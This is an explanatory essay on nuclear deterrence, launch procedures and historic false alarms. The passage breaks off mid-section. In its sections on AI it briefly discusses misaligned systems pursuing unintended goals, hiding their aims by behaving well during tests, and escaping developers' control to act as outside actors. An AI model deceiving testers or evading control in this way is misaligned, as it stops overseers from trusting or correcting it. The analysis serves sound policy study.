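# Nuclear launch authority and AI: how launch decisions are made, and whether an AI could be trusted with them or deterred by mutually assured destruction

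## Nuclear deterrence and the questions asked about AI

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by ensuring that any attacker would suffer unacceptable damage. A state that relies on it needs weapons that would survive an attack, and enough surviving people, sensors and communications to order their use afterwards. The Cold War strategists who developed the theory assumed that humans would read the warnings, make the decisions and fear the consequences. Artificial intelligence puts that assumption in doubt. Militaries are bringing AI into the systems around their nuclear forces, a few strategists want machines to guarantee retaliation, and some AI researchers worry about future systems that pursue aims of their own.

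### Arsenals in 2026

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Together they held an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook.

| State | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
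| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |

Deployed warheads sit on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The stockpile also includes warheads in central storage, which would need some preparation before use. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads are on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. Russia and the United States own about 83 per cent of the world's usable warheads. China's arsenal is growing fastest, but SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) notes that a Chinese stockpile of more than 1,000 warheads in 2030 would be only about a quarter the size of the current American or Russian one.

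All these figures are estimates, and they have become harder to check. New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia declared their long-range deployments, expired in February 2026 with no replacement. Britain and France have stopped publishing the size of their arsenals, and Israel does not acknowledge having one.

### Tactical and strategic use

Strategic weapons threaten an enemy's main military bases, industry and leadership. Tactical (or non-strategic) weapons are for the battlefield. The US Congressional Research Service's *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons* (2022) describes them as mostly shorter in range and lower in explosive power, for use against troops or facilities in the theatre of war. According to NTI's *Tactical Nuclear Weapons*, "tactical" in the American and Russian context usually covers land-based missiles with a range under 500 kilometres and air- and sea-launched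 weapons with a range under 600 kilometres. France classes all its deployed weapons as strategic.

Kristensen and Korda count about 200 tactical bombs in the American arsenal, roughly half of them at bases in Europe, and about 1,794 tactical warheads in the Russian one. A tactical bomb can be more powerful than the one that destroyed Hiroshima, which yielded about 15 kilotons (a kiloton is the force of a thousand tons of TNT). The American tactical bomb has settings from 0.3 to 50 kilotons. Some American submarines carry an 8-kiloton warhead on a missile that can cross an ocean, which makes it strategic by range and tactical by yield. The distinction that matters for a launch decision is whether the order is meant to change the course of a battle or to break the enemy state. An order to use a tactical weapon also does not have to be given within minutes of a warning.

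The United States is now looking for more tactical nuclear options. Liang (2026), in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, wants options for limited strikes that might keep escalation under control. Colby reasons that a president would probably refuse to order a large strategic strike because its consequences would far outweigh whatever the war was about. Donlevy (2026), in *New Tactical Nuclear Weapons are a Strategic Blunder*, calls the return to such weapons a mistake. Much of the wider argument depends on whether a nuclear war could stay small once it had begun, which no war has tested.

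### First strike, second strike and mutually assured destruction

A first strike is an opening nuclear attack, and a second strike is retaliation by the forces that survive it. An attacker who could destroy every enemy weapon in a first strike would not have to fear retaliation, so deterrence depends on the weapons that would survive. Missiles in silos are vulnerable because silos do not move. Kristensen and Korda write that one missile with several independently aimed warheads can threaten up to ten silos, which puts leaders under pressure in a crisis to fire before they lose their weapons. The United States and Russia have kept missiles on high alert for decades for this reason. High alert allows launch on warning, which means launching in response to sensor reports, before any enemy warhead has landed.

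Submarines ease the pressure to launch before an incoming attack lands. The United States has 14 that carry ballistic missiles. Each has room for 20 missiles, with an average of four or five warheads per missile. If an attack destroyed every American silo, every bomber and all but one fully loaded submarine, 80 to 100 warheads would remain, most with several times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Britain keeps at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times.

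Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on advanced AI, has argued that superintelligent systems could locate an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with swarms of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are less sure. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.) They note that churning seawater limits how far a submarine's engine noise and other useful information can travel, however capable the AI analyzing it, and that a state that foresaw the danger would harden its forces. That hardening might include dangerous steps, such as giving more people launch authority or rigging weapons to fire automatically.

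Mutually assured destruction, or MAD, is a situation in which two enemies could each absorb a first strike and still destroy the other with their surviving forces, so neither gains by attacking. American officials under Robert McNamara, defense secretary in the 1960s, had spoken of "assured destruction". In 1969 the strategist Donald Brennan added "mutual" as a jibe, so that the acronym would be MAD. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*, Brennan accepted that technology and politics might make the condition inevitable for a time, but he objected to policymakers who seemed content to stay in it.

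MAD is therefore primarily a situation, which exists when enough warheads would survive an attack and reach their targets, whatever either government plans. A government can be in that situation while planning for something else. According to Brendan Green's history of the period, discussed in the Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable*, American policymakers between 1969 and 1979 were not convinced that a nuclear stalemate existed. US forces have traditionally had the task of "damage limitation", which Liang explains as preventing an enemy from retaliating effectively against an American first strike. Washington has also refused Chinese requests to acknowledge that the two countries are vulnerable to each other, although Colby came close to doing so in August 2026. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023) objects to commentators who treat MAD, meaning a plan to hit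 cities and industry ("countervalue" targets) rather than military forces ("counterforce" targets), as current American strategy.

In *Buy like a MADman, use like a NUT*, the philosopher David Lewis described MAD as a policy that combines a choice of which forces to buy with intentions about how to use them if war came. He thought a state could keep one part and drop the other. Handing a launch decision to an AI would change who or what holds the intentions, but not the forces themselves.

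The intentions matter because deterrence depends on what the enemy believes. A threat is credible to the extent that its target believes the other side would carry it out. Nuclear threats can lack credibility because retaliation cannot bring back a destroyed city. A leader who has just suffered a first strike may see little point in retaliating, and an attacker might gamble on that. Threats to use nuclear weapons first are even less credible. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that carrying one out against a state with a secure second strike would be irrational. The nuclear taboo, a norm against nuclear use that restrains leaders independently of any fear of retaliation, makes such threats even harder to believe. Threats are also less credible when little is at stake. Goldstein and Salib give the example of Ukraine, where the United States could not credibly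 threaten Russia with a nuclear strike because too little was at stake for Americans to risk retaliation.

### From warning to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, procedures and links through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends orders to its forces. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, explain that the American system must meet an "always/never" requirement. The forces must always be able to carry out a president's order, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without such an order. Measures that help meet one half of the requirement can easily make the other harder to meet.

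The launch process has four steps: warning, decision, authentication and execution. In the United States, the warning comes from satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that track the missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the assessment draws on two independent sources working on different physical principles. The president has sole authority to decide. According to the Congressional Research Service, he would hear from the defense secretary and military leaders in an emergency conference, but needs nobody's consent, and could choose a prepared war plan or, if there were time, ask for another. To authenticate the order, he proves his identity to officers at the Pentagon with codes from a card he carries. Execution begins when the order reaches US Strategic Command, which readies the weapons for launch. A missile from Russian territory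 would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide if he wanted to fire before the warheads landed. He could also wait and retaliate later, because US submarines would survive the attack.

### Language models, agents and misalignment

Much of the current debate about AI concerns large language models. These programs learn from vast quantities of text to predict what comes next, and further training enables them to answer questions and follow instructions. A model with access to tools, such as a browser or the means to run code, can work as an agent. It takes a goal, chooses a step, observes the result and chooses the next step, often without a person approving each step. Older and narrower kinds of AI, such as software that sorts satellite images, also matter,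 mainly for warning of an attack.

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend and would not approve. This can happen because developers shape a model's goals by rewarding good behaviour during training, rather than writing the goals in by hand, and different goals can earn the same reward. A model that aims to be honest and one that aims to please its grader will give the same answers until the honest answer is unwelcome. Saying that such a system "wants" an outcome means that its behaviour steers towards that outcome, and does not imply that it has feelings or consciousness.

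### Three roles for an AI

An AI could affect a nuclear launch as an adviser in the chain of command, as the holder of launch authority, or as an outside actor.

An AI adviser filters sensor data, estimates what the enemy is doing or drafts options, and a person decides. Official American plans give AI this role. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said that AI would speed up human decisions while a human stayed "in the loop", meaning that nothing happens until a person authorises it. (With a human "on the loop", the machine acts unless a person stops it.) Kristensen and Korda assume that present uses are more modest, such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, though secrecy makes that hard to confirm. An adviser can still influence the outcome. Daryl Kimball, in Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), warns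 that commanders under pressure may receive machine-generated lists of options that leave out the inventive ones. They may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should raise doubts.

If an AI held launch authority, its output would be the launch decision. The attraction for a government is that its threats would be more credible, because an enemy has less reason to doubt that a machine would carry out a threat than that a leader would. Schwartz and Horowitz fear that a state could use this credibility for aggression as well as defence, by automating a threat that nobody would believe if it depended on a human.

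An outside actor has no place in any country's chain of command. People usually have in mind a misaligned system that has escaped its developers' control and has aims that a nuclear war, or the threat of one, might help or hinder. Goldstein and Salib do not discuss this case. They treat advanced AI as an instrument of the country that owns it, so deterrence can work in the familiar way, by threatening that country's government. An AI acting for itself has no government to threaten, and what it would stand to lose in a nuclear war has to be worked out from the beginning. The roles can also overlap, since a misaligned adviser would be inside the chain of command but have an outsider's aims.

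### What trust and "respecting MAD" mean

Trusting an AI with launch decisions could mean believing that it makes few mistakes, or that it shares the goals of its principals, the people it acts for. Neither belief is evidence for the other. An AI that shared its principals' goals could still mistake a sensor fault for an attack and start a war they dreaded. If it never misread a sensor, it could still use that skill to pursue its own goals.

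Mistakes are also easier to measure than aims. Testers can count mistakes wherever they know the right answer, although for nuclear warning they have only false alarms and simulations, with no data from a real attack. Aims are harder to establish because a test shows only how a system behaves during the test, and a system with hidden aims would have reason to behave well while people were watching. People may also disagree about whose wishes an AI should follow. An AI that refused an order to kill millions of people would fail the "always" half of the always/never requirement. The president who gave the order would call the refusal a malfunction, but many citizens might disagree.

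Asking whether an AI would "respect MAD" likewise means asking both whether it would refrain from striking first and whether it would retaliate if struck. MAD deters only if each side expects the other to retaliate, so an AI that would never strike first could still weaken deterrence. If a state gave launch authority to an AI that would never fire, the AI would pose no danger of a first strike, but an enemy who learned this could attack without fear of retaliation. An AI certain to retaliate has the opposite problem, because if it responded to a false warning, it would be launching a first strike.

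An AI's reason for restraint also matters. If it held back only from fear of retaliation, it would have no reason to do so once it found a way to disarm the other side, but it still would if it shared something like the nuclear taboo. The question of retaliation does not arise for an AI that is an outside actor with no weapons of its own. The remaining questions are whether it would refrain from provoking a nuclear war between others, and whether any threat humans could make would give it a reason to refrain.

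## How an attack warning is produced, and the false alarms

Warning satellites are normally the first to detect a ballistic missile attack, by the heat of the missiles' motors, which burn for the first few minutes of flight. As satellite and radar data come in, a command centre judges whether they make sense, and officers confer by telephone. If they still think the threat is real, the leader joins the call. No nuclear missile attack has ever tested this sequence, so outsiders have to judge it mainly from its false alarms.

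### Sensors, conferences and minutes

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators who investigated two false alarms, describes the American procedure. Computers compare the heat a satellite detects with the signatures of earlier missile launches. Natural events in the atmosphere and on the ground can look much the same, but engineers cannot simply make the satellites less sensitive, because they might then miss a launch. Coastal radars would detect a submarine-launched missile within minutes, and the northern radars would detect land-based missiles several minutes after that. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes improvements since then, including newer infrared satellites and upgraded radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain, Massachusetts and California, but the satellites would still probably give the first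 sign of an attack. Much of the detection is automatic, though people still interpret the results (Agahi, 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*).

The data go to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command in Colorado, which sends the other command posts a warning and its level of confidence in that warning. In 1980 any doubtful signal led to a "missile display conference", in which duty officers compared their information. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and forces could take steps to survive an attack. A "missile attack conference" would bring in the president.

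Most alarms ended at the lowest level, the display conference. In 1979 there were 1,544 display conferences for routine reasons and 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 routine ones and 69 about possible threats. Hart and Goldwater count only four threat assessment conferences in those eighteen months. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), lists five because it includes a repeat of one failure three days later. As of October 1980, nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

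The table shows roughly how many minutes are left before impact. The detection times come from the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records, and apply to the radars of the 1960s and the first warning satellites. The last row assumes that officers wait for radar and then confer for five or six minutes, about as long as they took during two of the alarms of 1979 and 1980.

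| Point in the sequence | Land-based missile | Submarine-launched missile |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | About 30 | Perhaps 15, fewer from close to the coast |
| Satellite detection | 25 to 30 | Most of the flight |
| Radar detection | About 15 | 3 to 7 |
| End of the conference, leader decides | 9 or 10 | 2 at most |

In practice, officers would start to confer as soon as a satellite raised the alarm, which saves time but leaves them with data from only one kind of sensor. A false alarm on 3 October 1979 showed how little time there could be. The Pentagon rang Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, at four in the morning to report a submarine-launched missile off the coast of Oregon. A radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022),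 Odom said the call had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

### The two-sensor rule

The United States checks an attack warning against two different kinds of sensor, a practice called dual phenomenology. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket motor to an infrared satellite, but it gives a radar nothing to track. The moon returns a radar echo, but it does not look like a rocket motor to the satellite.

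Hays links the Pentagon's guidance on how far officers should believe a warning to the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. The practice of confirming a warning with a second sensor is older. Hart and Goldwater described it in 1980 as a feature of the system "for many years". The guidance's published wording does not forbid a president to act on one sensor, and Hays thinks a satellite warning alone might be enough to wake him. Confirmation also takes time. In the older figures, radar detected a land-based missile 10 to 15 minutes after satellites did, a delay of up to half the flight.

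Screens at different command posts can show the same false warning if they rely on the same source. In 1980 the satellites and coastal radars sent data straight to all four main command posts, which also received NORAD's processed version. Data from every other sensor reached them only through NORAD. An error at NORAD could therefore put a false attack on screens across the country even though no sensor had detected anything.

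### What an alarm is worth

After an alarm, the probability that an attack is under way depends on both the sensor's accuracy and the prior probability, which is how likely an attack was before the alarm. Bayes' theorem combines the two.

Suppose, for illustration, that a sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm 1% of the time when there is no attack. An alarm is then 99 times as likely during an attack as at any other time, so each alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 99.

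On a quiet day, the prior probability of an attack might be one in a million. In a million such cases there would be one real attack, which the sensor would almost certainly detect, and about 10,000 false alarms. A single alarm would therefore mean about a 0.01% chance of a real attack. If two sensors err independently, both would give a false alarm in only about 100 of the million cases, so alarms from both would mean about a 1% chance. The commander should still assume that the warning is false.

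In a crisis, the prior probability of an attack might be one in a thousand. A million cases would then include 1,000 attacks. One sensor would detect 990 of them and give 9,990 false alarms, so a single alarm would mean about a 9% chance of attack. Both sensors would detect about 980 of the attacks and both give false alarms about 100 times, so two alarms would mean about a 91% chance. A commander should disbelieve the same two alarms on a quiet day, because the prior is much lower. The sensors don't supply that prior, which comes from the commander's view of world politics.

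The absence of an alarm can also be evidence. In this example, if the satellite reports a missile and the radar detects nothing, the two results cancel out, and the probability returns to what it was before. An empty radar screen counts as evidence only once the missile should be in the radar's view.

The 91% also depends on the sensors' errors being independent. If whatever misleads one sensor tends to mislead the other, the second alarm adds much less evidence of an attack. The next table changes only the chance that the second sensor gives a false alarm when the first has done so.

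| Chance that the second sensor repeats the error | Probability of attack after two alarms, quiet day | Probability of attack after two alarms, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 50% | 0.02% | 16% |
| 100% | 0.01% | 9% |

If the second sensor repeats one in ten of the first sensor's errors, the crisis figure falls from near-certainty to about 50%. If it repeats all of them, it adds no information. Two sensors can make the same error because they share a computer or a communications line, or because one real event misleads them both.

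### Thule, October 1960

On 5 October 1960 a new American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland signalled a missile attack after picking up echoes from the rising moon. NORAD went on high alert, but officers quickly understood that the warning was false. They could not check it against a second kind of sensor, because the first of the Defense Support Program's infrared warning satellites was not launched until 1970. Part of the evidence against an attack was that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a session of the United Nations. A Soviet attack that week was therefore unlikely, which corresponds to a very low prior in the Bayesian example.

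### NORAD's test data, November 1979

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. A simulated attack that NORAD used to test its computers had got into the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive calls that account a distortion, and NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request failed for lack of money.

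*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) contains the official explanation given to President Carter. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, wrote that officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed anomalies within a minute. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no attack. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. In the meantime, ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. Brown stressed that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft.

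According to a later summary by the National Security Archive, however, 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens, and NORAD concluded eight minutes into the alarm that an attack was under way. That is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes, but Brown was writing to reassure the president. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, told the most dramatic version in his memoirs. In it, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was one minute from telephoning Carter about 2,200 missiles when Odom called to say that other systems had detected nothing. This story is weak evidence that the alarm almost reached the president, because Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, and the early-morning call documented in Odom's own records is the one about Oregon, five weeks earlier.

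News of the false alert reached Moscow, through the newspapers if not earlier. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that the alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought Brezhnev had a point. He told his superiors that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

### The faulty chip, June 1980

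At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The command post telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but the duty controller still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

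A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarm. To check its lines, NORAD continuously sent the command posts a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's staff had no display of what they were sending, so they could not see the mistake.

Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts recognised the data as false within minutes, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. The officer in charge at the Pentagon then called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everybody knew there was no threat. This triggered precautions, and the airborne command post of US forces in the Pacific prepared for takeoff. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed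 that the alarm was false.

Three days later, engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false alarm happened again. Bomber crews started their engines a second time. NORAD then changed the format of the line-checking message and gave its staff a display of outgoing warnings. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had been instructed to alert the bombers at any indication of attack, but now had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' own data under most conditions. The Air Force also paid $16 million for a separate test facility to prevent a repeat of the 1979 false alarm. These repairs dealt with faults that had already occurred, and in 1985 GAO found that "the false events have not stopped".

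### Petrov, September 1983

*The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) retells the usual account of the best-known false alarm, which occurred in the Soviet Union shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a command centre outside Moscow when his computer reported, with its highest level of confidence, that the United States had launched five land-based missiles. Petrov telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as rocket motors.

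All five "launches" came from the same satellite system under the same lighting, so they were hardly better evidence than one. In a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, described the service's "main objective" from 1981 as not missing the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. By September 1983, when the alarm occurred, Andropov led the country. Soviet officers therefore had reason to think an attack more likely, even before any warning appeared, than American officers would have.

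Petrov said in interviews from the 1990s onward that he had never been certain of his decision, and knew he was right only when more than twenty minutes had passed and nothing had landed. The table lists his reasons for doubt and whether a machine could have had them.

| Petrov's reason | Could a machine have had it? |
|---|---|
| Five missiles were too few for a surprise attack | Yes, if its designers had included an expected size of attack. The same rule would dismiss a real but limited strike. |
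| The satellite system was new and he did not trust it | Partly. It could give the satellites less weight, but someone would have to tell it to, as a new system has little record to learn from. |
| Staff watching the satellite images could see no missiles | Yes, if it received the images as a separate check. |
| Ground radars had detected nothing | Yes, but this counted as evidence only once the missiles should have risen above the horizon. |
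| The warning had passed some thirty automatic checks suspiciously easily | Only if its designers had thought of an unusually strong signal as a sign of error. |
| He had a gut feeling, and did not want to be the one who started a war | Not the feeling. It could treat a false launch as far worse than a late one, if people chose those values for it. |

Most of the list is ordinary evidence that a better program could have used. Nazir and Imtiaz emphasize that Petrov knew enough about the satellite system to know it could fail. That knowledge is the hardest item to automate, because data from a faulty system may contain no sign of the fault. Petrov could doubt the whole system because he had learned about it from sources other than its screen. An officer without that background, following the same procedure, might have passed the warning on.

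### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists in northern Norway launched a large research rocket to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw a fast-climbing object that resembled a missile from an American submarine. A single missile could have been the start of an attack, since a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere might blind Russia's radars before a larger strike. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews. The alert went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes, tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch.

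The two-sensor rule offers little protection against this kind of mistake, because the rocket was real and an infrared satellite and a radar could both have detected it correctly. The uncertainty was about whose rocket it was and where it was going. American officers had faced a similar problem in March 1980, when a Soviet submarine fired training missiles near the Kuril Islands and the possible paths of one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that he joined the call within a minute of its start. The call ended five minutes later, once the officers knew that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

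### How close the alarms came to war

People usually conclude from these events that human judgement prevented a nuclear war. Nazir and Imtiaz write that if Petrov had passed the warning on, a Soviet retaliatory strike "would have been almost certain". *Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 Chatham House report by Lewis, Williams, Pelopidas and colleagues, examines 13 cases of near nuclear use, including a Soviet submarine incident in 1962. It concludes that individuals prevented nuclear use several times, often by disobeying protocol.

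That lesson applies only loosely to the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, when nobody had to disobey anyone and a launch would still have required several more decisions. Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" had the United States been close to nuclear war in June 1980, and they defended the order to start the bombers' engines as a sensible precaution. GAO judged the danger to be greater. It wrote in a 1981 report that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and testified to Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two positions are compatible, because the president was not about to order a strike, but aircraft were moving in response to an attack that did not exist, and Soviet officers might have noticed. When reporters asked whether American and Soviet alerts could set each other off in a chain reaction,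 a Pentagon official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that the same faults could have had worse results during a political crisis or a real Soviet missile test. He thinks officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a careless technician rather than their own design of the command system. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and leading critic of nuclear alert practices, thought the safeguards had weakened in the late 1970s, when American war plans came to include an option to launch while under attack.

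Petrov's case is more open to dispute. In 2006 the Russian mission to the United Nations denied that one officer could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a launch decision would have needed confirmation from several systems, including ground radars. Russia had an interest in saying so, but the point is reasonable. A report from Petrov would have alarmed his superiors without launching anything, and a few minutes later the radars would have shown no missiles. Whether his superiors would have waited for the radars depends on how frightened they were. The National Security Archive's documents show that senior Soviet figures feared a Western first strike "to varying degrees". The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), argues that later writers have greatly exaggerated the danger of that autumn. The evidence is too mixed to justify the words "almost certain".

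How far a false alarm goes up the chain of command is a poor measure of how close it came to causing a launch. The alarm over the Norwegian rocket went furthest, but it may have been among the less dangerous. Russia and the United States were on fairly good terms, and Yeltsin had little reason to expect an attack. He was also fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya, which gave him a motive to publicise a moment when he looked in command.

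### The missing half of the record

Even if people made the right call every time, the record is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems. A machine that labelled every warning a false alarm would have been right in 1960, 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995, but it would be useless because it would also dismiss a real attack. Since there has never been a real attack, nobody knows how often the people who dismissed these warnings would have dismissed a true one. In 1980, Hart and Goldwater wrote that the controllers had handled bad data well, but questioned whether they could have dealt with a real attack that followed it.

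Five successes are also too few to show how reliably officers catch dangerous false alarms. If officers catch 99.9% of them, the chance of catching five out of five is 99.5%, but if they catch only 90%, the chance is still 59%. The record is therefore less than twice as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, even though missing one dangerous alarm in ten would be a dangerously high failure rate.

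The survivorship objection goes further, implying that the five successes are no evidence of skill at all. If one of these alarms had led to an all-out nuclear war, there might be no historians to write about it. Anyone able to read the record would therefore find that every alarm ended harmlessly, whether the officers were excellent or merely lucky.

That conclusion is too sweeping, because many failures, such as a single missile launched by mistake or a limited exchange started by a false alarm, would have left survivors who knew about them. Neither has happened, which is some evidence of safety. The list of near misses is probably incomplete, however, because governments keep many of the records secret. The public did not learn until 2012 that a third false alert, on 28 May 1980, had preceded the two in June, and Soviet and Chinese records are far less open than American ones.

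The details of each false alarm are better evidence than the fact that none led to a launch. In 1979 and 1980 the satellites and radars contradicted the false warnings within minutes, and any competent officer who checked them would have reached the same answer. Those cases support the practice of comparing independent sensors. Petrov, however, had to decide before the radars could confirm or contradict the warning, and his correct decision depended on who happened to be on duty that night.

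## Who can order a launch, and how the order is carried out

An American president can order a nuclear strike but must rely on officers to launch the missiles, and those officers have no right to order a strike themselves. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) compares the procedures of all nine nuclear-armed states and finds this split between authority and ability in most, if not all, of them. A launch therefore needs several people to cooperate, and most of the safeguards exist to ensure that they do so only when the right person gives the order.

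### Why the president decides alone

The president's sole authority began as a restraint on generals. The written order to use atomic bombs on Japan in 1945 cited the approval of the secretary of war and the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, and *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) finds little sign that President Truman was involved in it. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Marshall wrote on a memo that nobody was to drop a third bomb without the president's express authority. Truman had told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

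In 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, President Truman refused to give the armed forces custody of atomic bombs. He did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one, and the weapons then had no locks to stop such an officer. That September the National Security Council adopted NSC-30, a paper that left the decision to use them to the president.

Truman adopted sole presidential authority to make nuclear use less likely, but its main justification now is speed. Once Soviet missiles could reach the United States in half an hour, officials came to defend it as the way to answer an attack before it landed, because one person can decide faster than a committee. Lawyers usually derive the power from the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. President Kennedy was less sure of its basis, and told the Danish foreign minister in 1962 that he held it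 because of history, not logic.

### The briefcase, the card and the conference

A military aide stays close to the president at all times, carrying a briefcase known as the football. It weighs about 40 pounds and holds the "black book", a set of strike options that planners have prepared and lawyers have reviewed. Jimmy Carter complained that the original war plans were too dense for a quick decision, and planners cut them down to a list that a later aide compared to a Denny's breakfast menu. If the president asked for a new option, planners at Strategic Command could put together a small strike fairly quickly during a crisis, but not one with hundreds of weapons and new objectives.

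Public sources disagree about whether the briefcase can also send the launch order. Knight-Boyle and the Congressional Research Service say it can. Lewis and Tertrais think it only stores the options, and that the president would give the order over a separate secure line.

The president's identification card, known as the "biscuit", carries codes from the National Security Agency. The codes only authenticate the order, although many people think they launch the missiles. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his card for months, and the FBI recovered Ronald Reagan's from a hospital bin after he was shot in 1981.

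If the president wants to discuss a strike, the duty officer at the Pentagon's National Military Command Center opens a "nuclear decision conference", a more formal call than the emergency conference that follows an attack warning. The head of Strategic Command would probably explain the options, and other senior advisers would join if they were reachable and the president wanted to hear from them. In *A Sobering Duty*, a history of how each president since Truman has handled sole authority, Kos and Gibbons (2025) write that the conference in practice requires consultation, although no law does. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said in 2021 that he was part of the "chain of communication" but not of the chain of command.

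The defense secretary's role is less clear. Brian McKeon, a former acting head of policy at the Pentagon, testified to the Senate in 2017 that a launch order runs from the president through the secretary to Strategic Command. William Perry, a former defense secretary, said it can go straight from the president to the commanders and the secretary has no power to stop it. Bruce Blair, the critic of alert practices, also said the secretary does not have to confirm the order. They disagreed about who passes the order on, but none of them thought the secretary had a veto.

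To authenticate the order, the duty officer reads out a challenge code and the president answers from the card, reportedly with two letters of the military alphabet. The command centre then turns the order into an emergency action message of about 150 characters. The message identifies the strike plan and launch time, and contains the codes crews need to verify the order and unlock the weapons. Staff could send it about a minute after the president spoke. If an attack destroyed the Pentagon, an airborne command post could send it instead.

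### Crews, keys and locks

From this point down the chain of command, the two-person rule prevents anyone from completing a critical step alone. Each launch crew keeps sealed codes in a safe and compares them with the codes in the message. If the codes match, the order is genuine as far as the crew can tell.

Land-based missiles are grouped into squadrons of 50, each with five launch centres and two officers in each centre. The officers load the strike plan into the launch computer, unlock the missiles with the codes from the message, and turn their keys together at the set time. This counts as one "vote" to launch, and two votes out of five are enough to fire the squadron's missiles. The missiles could leave their silos within two minutes of the order reaching the crews.

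The voting rule protects against a rogue crew, because two officers who decided to start a war would need two more in another launch centre, and codes that none of the four had. It also prevents a few refusals from stopping a valid order, and the missiles could still launch even if six of the ten officers refused. The table assumes, for illustration, that each officer decides independently and that a single refusal removes that crew's vote.

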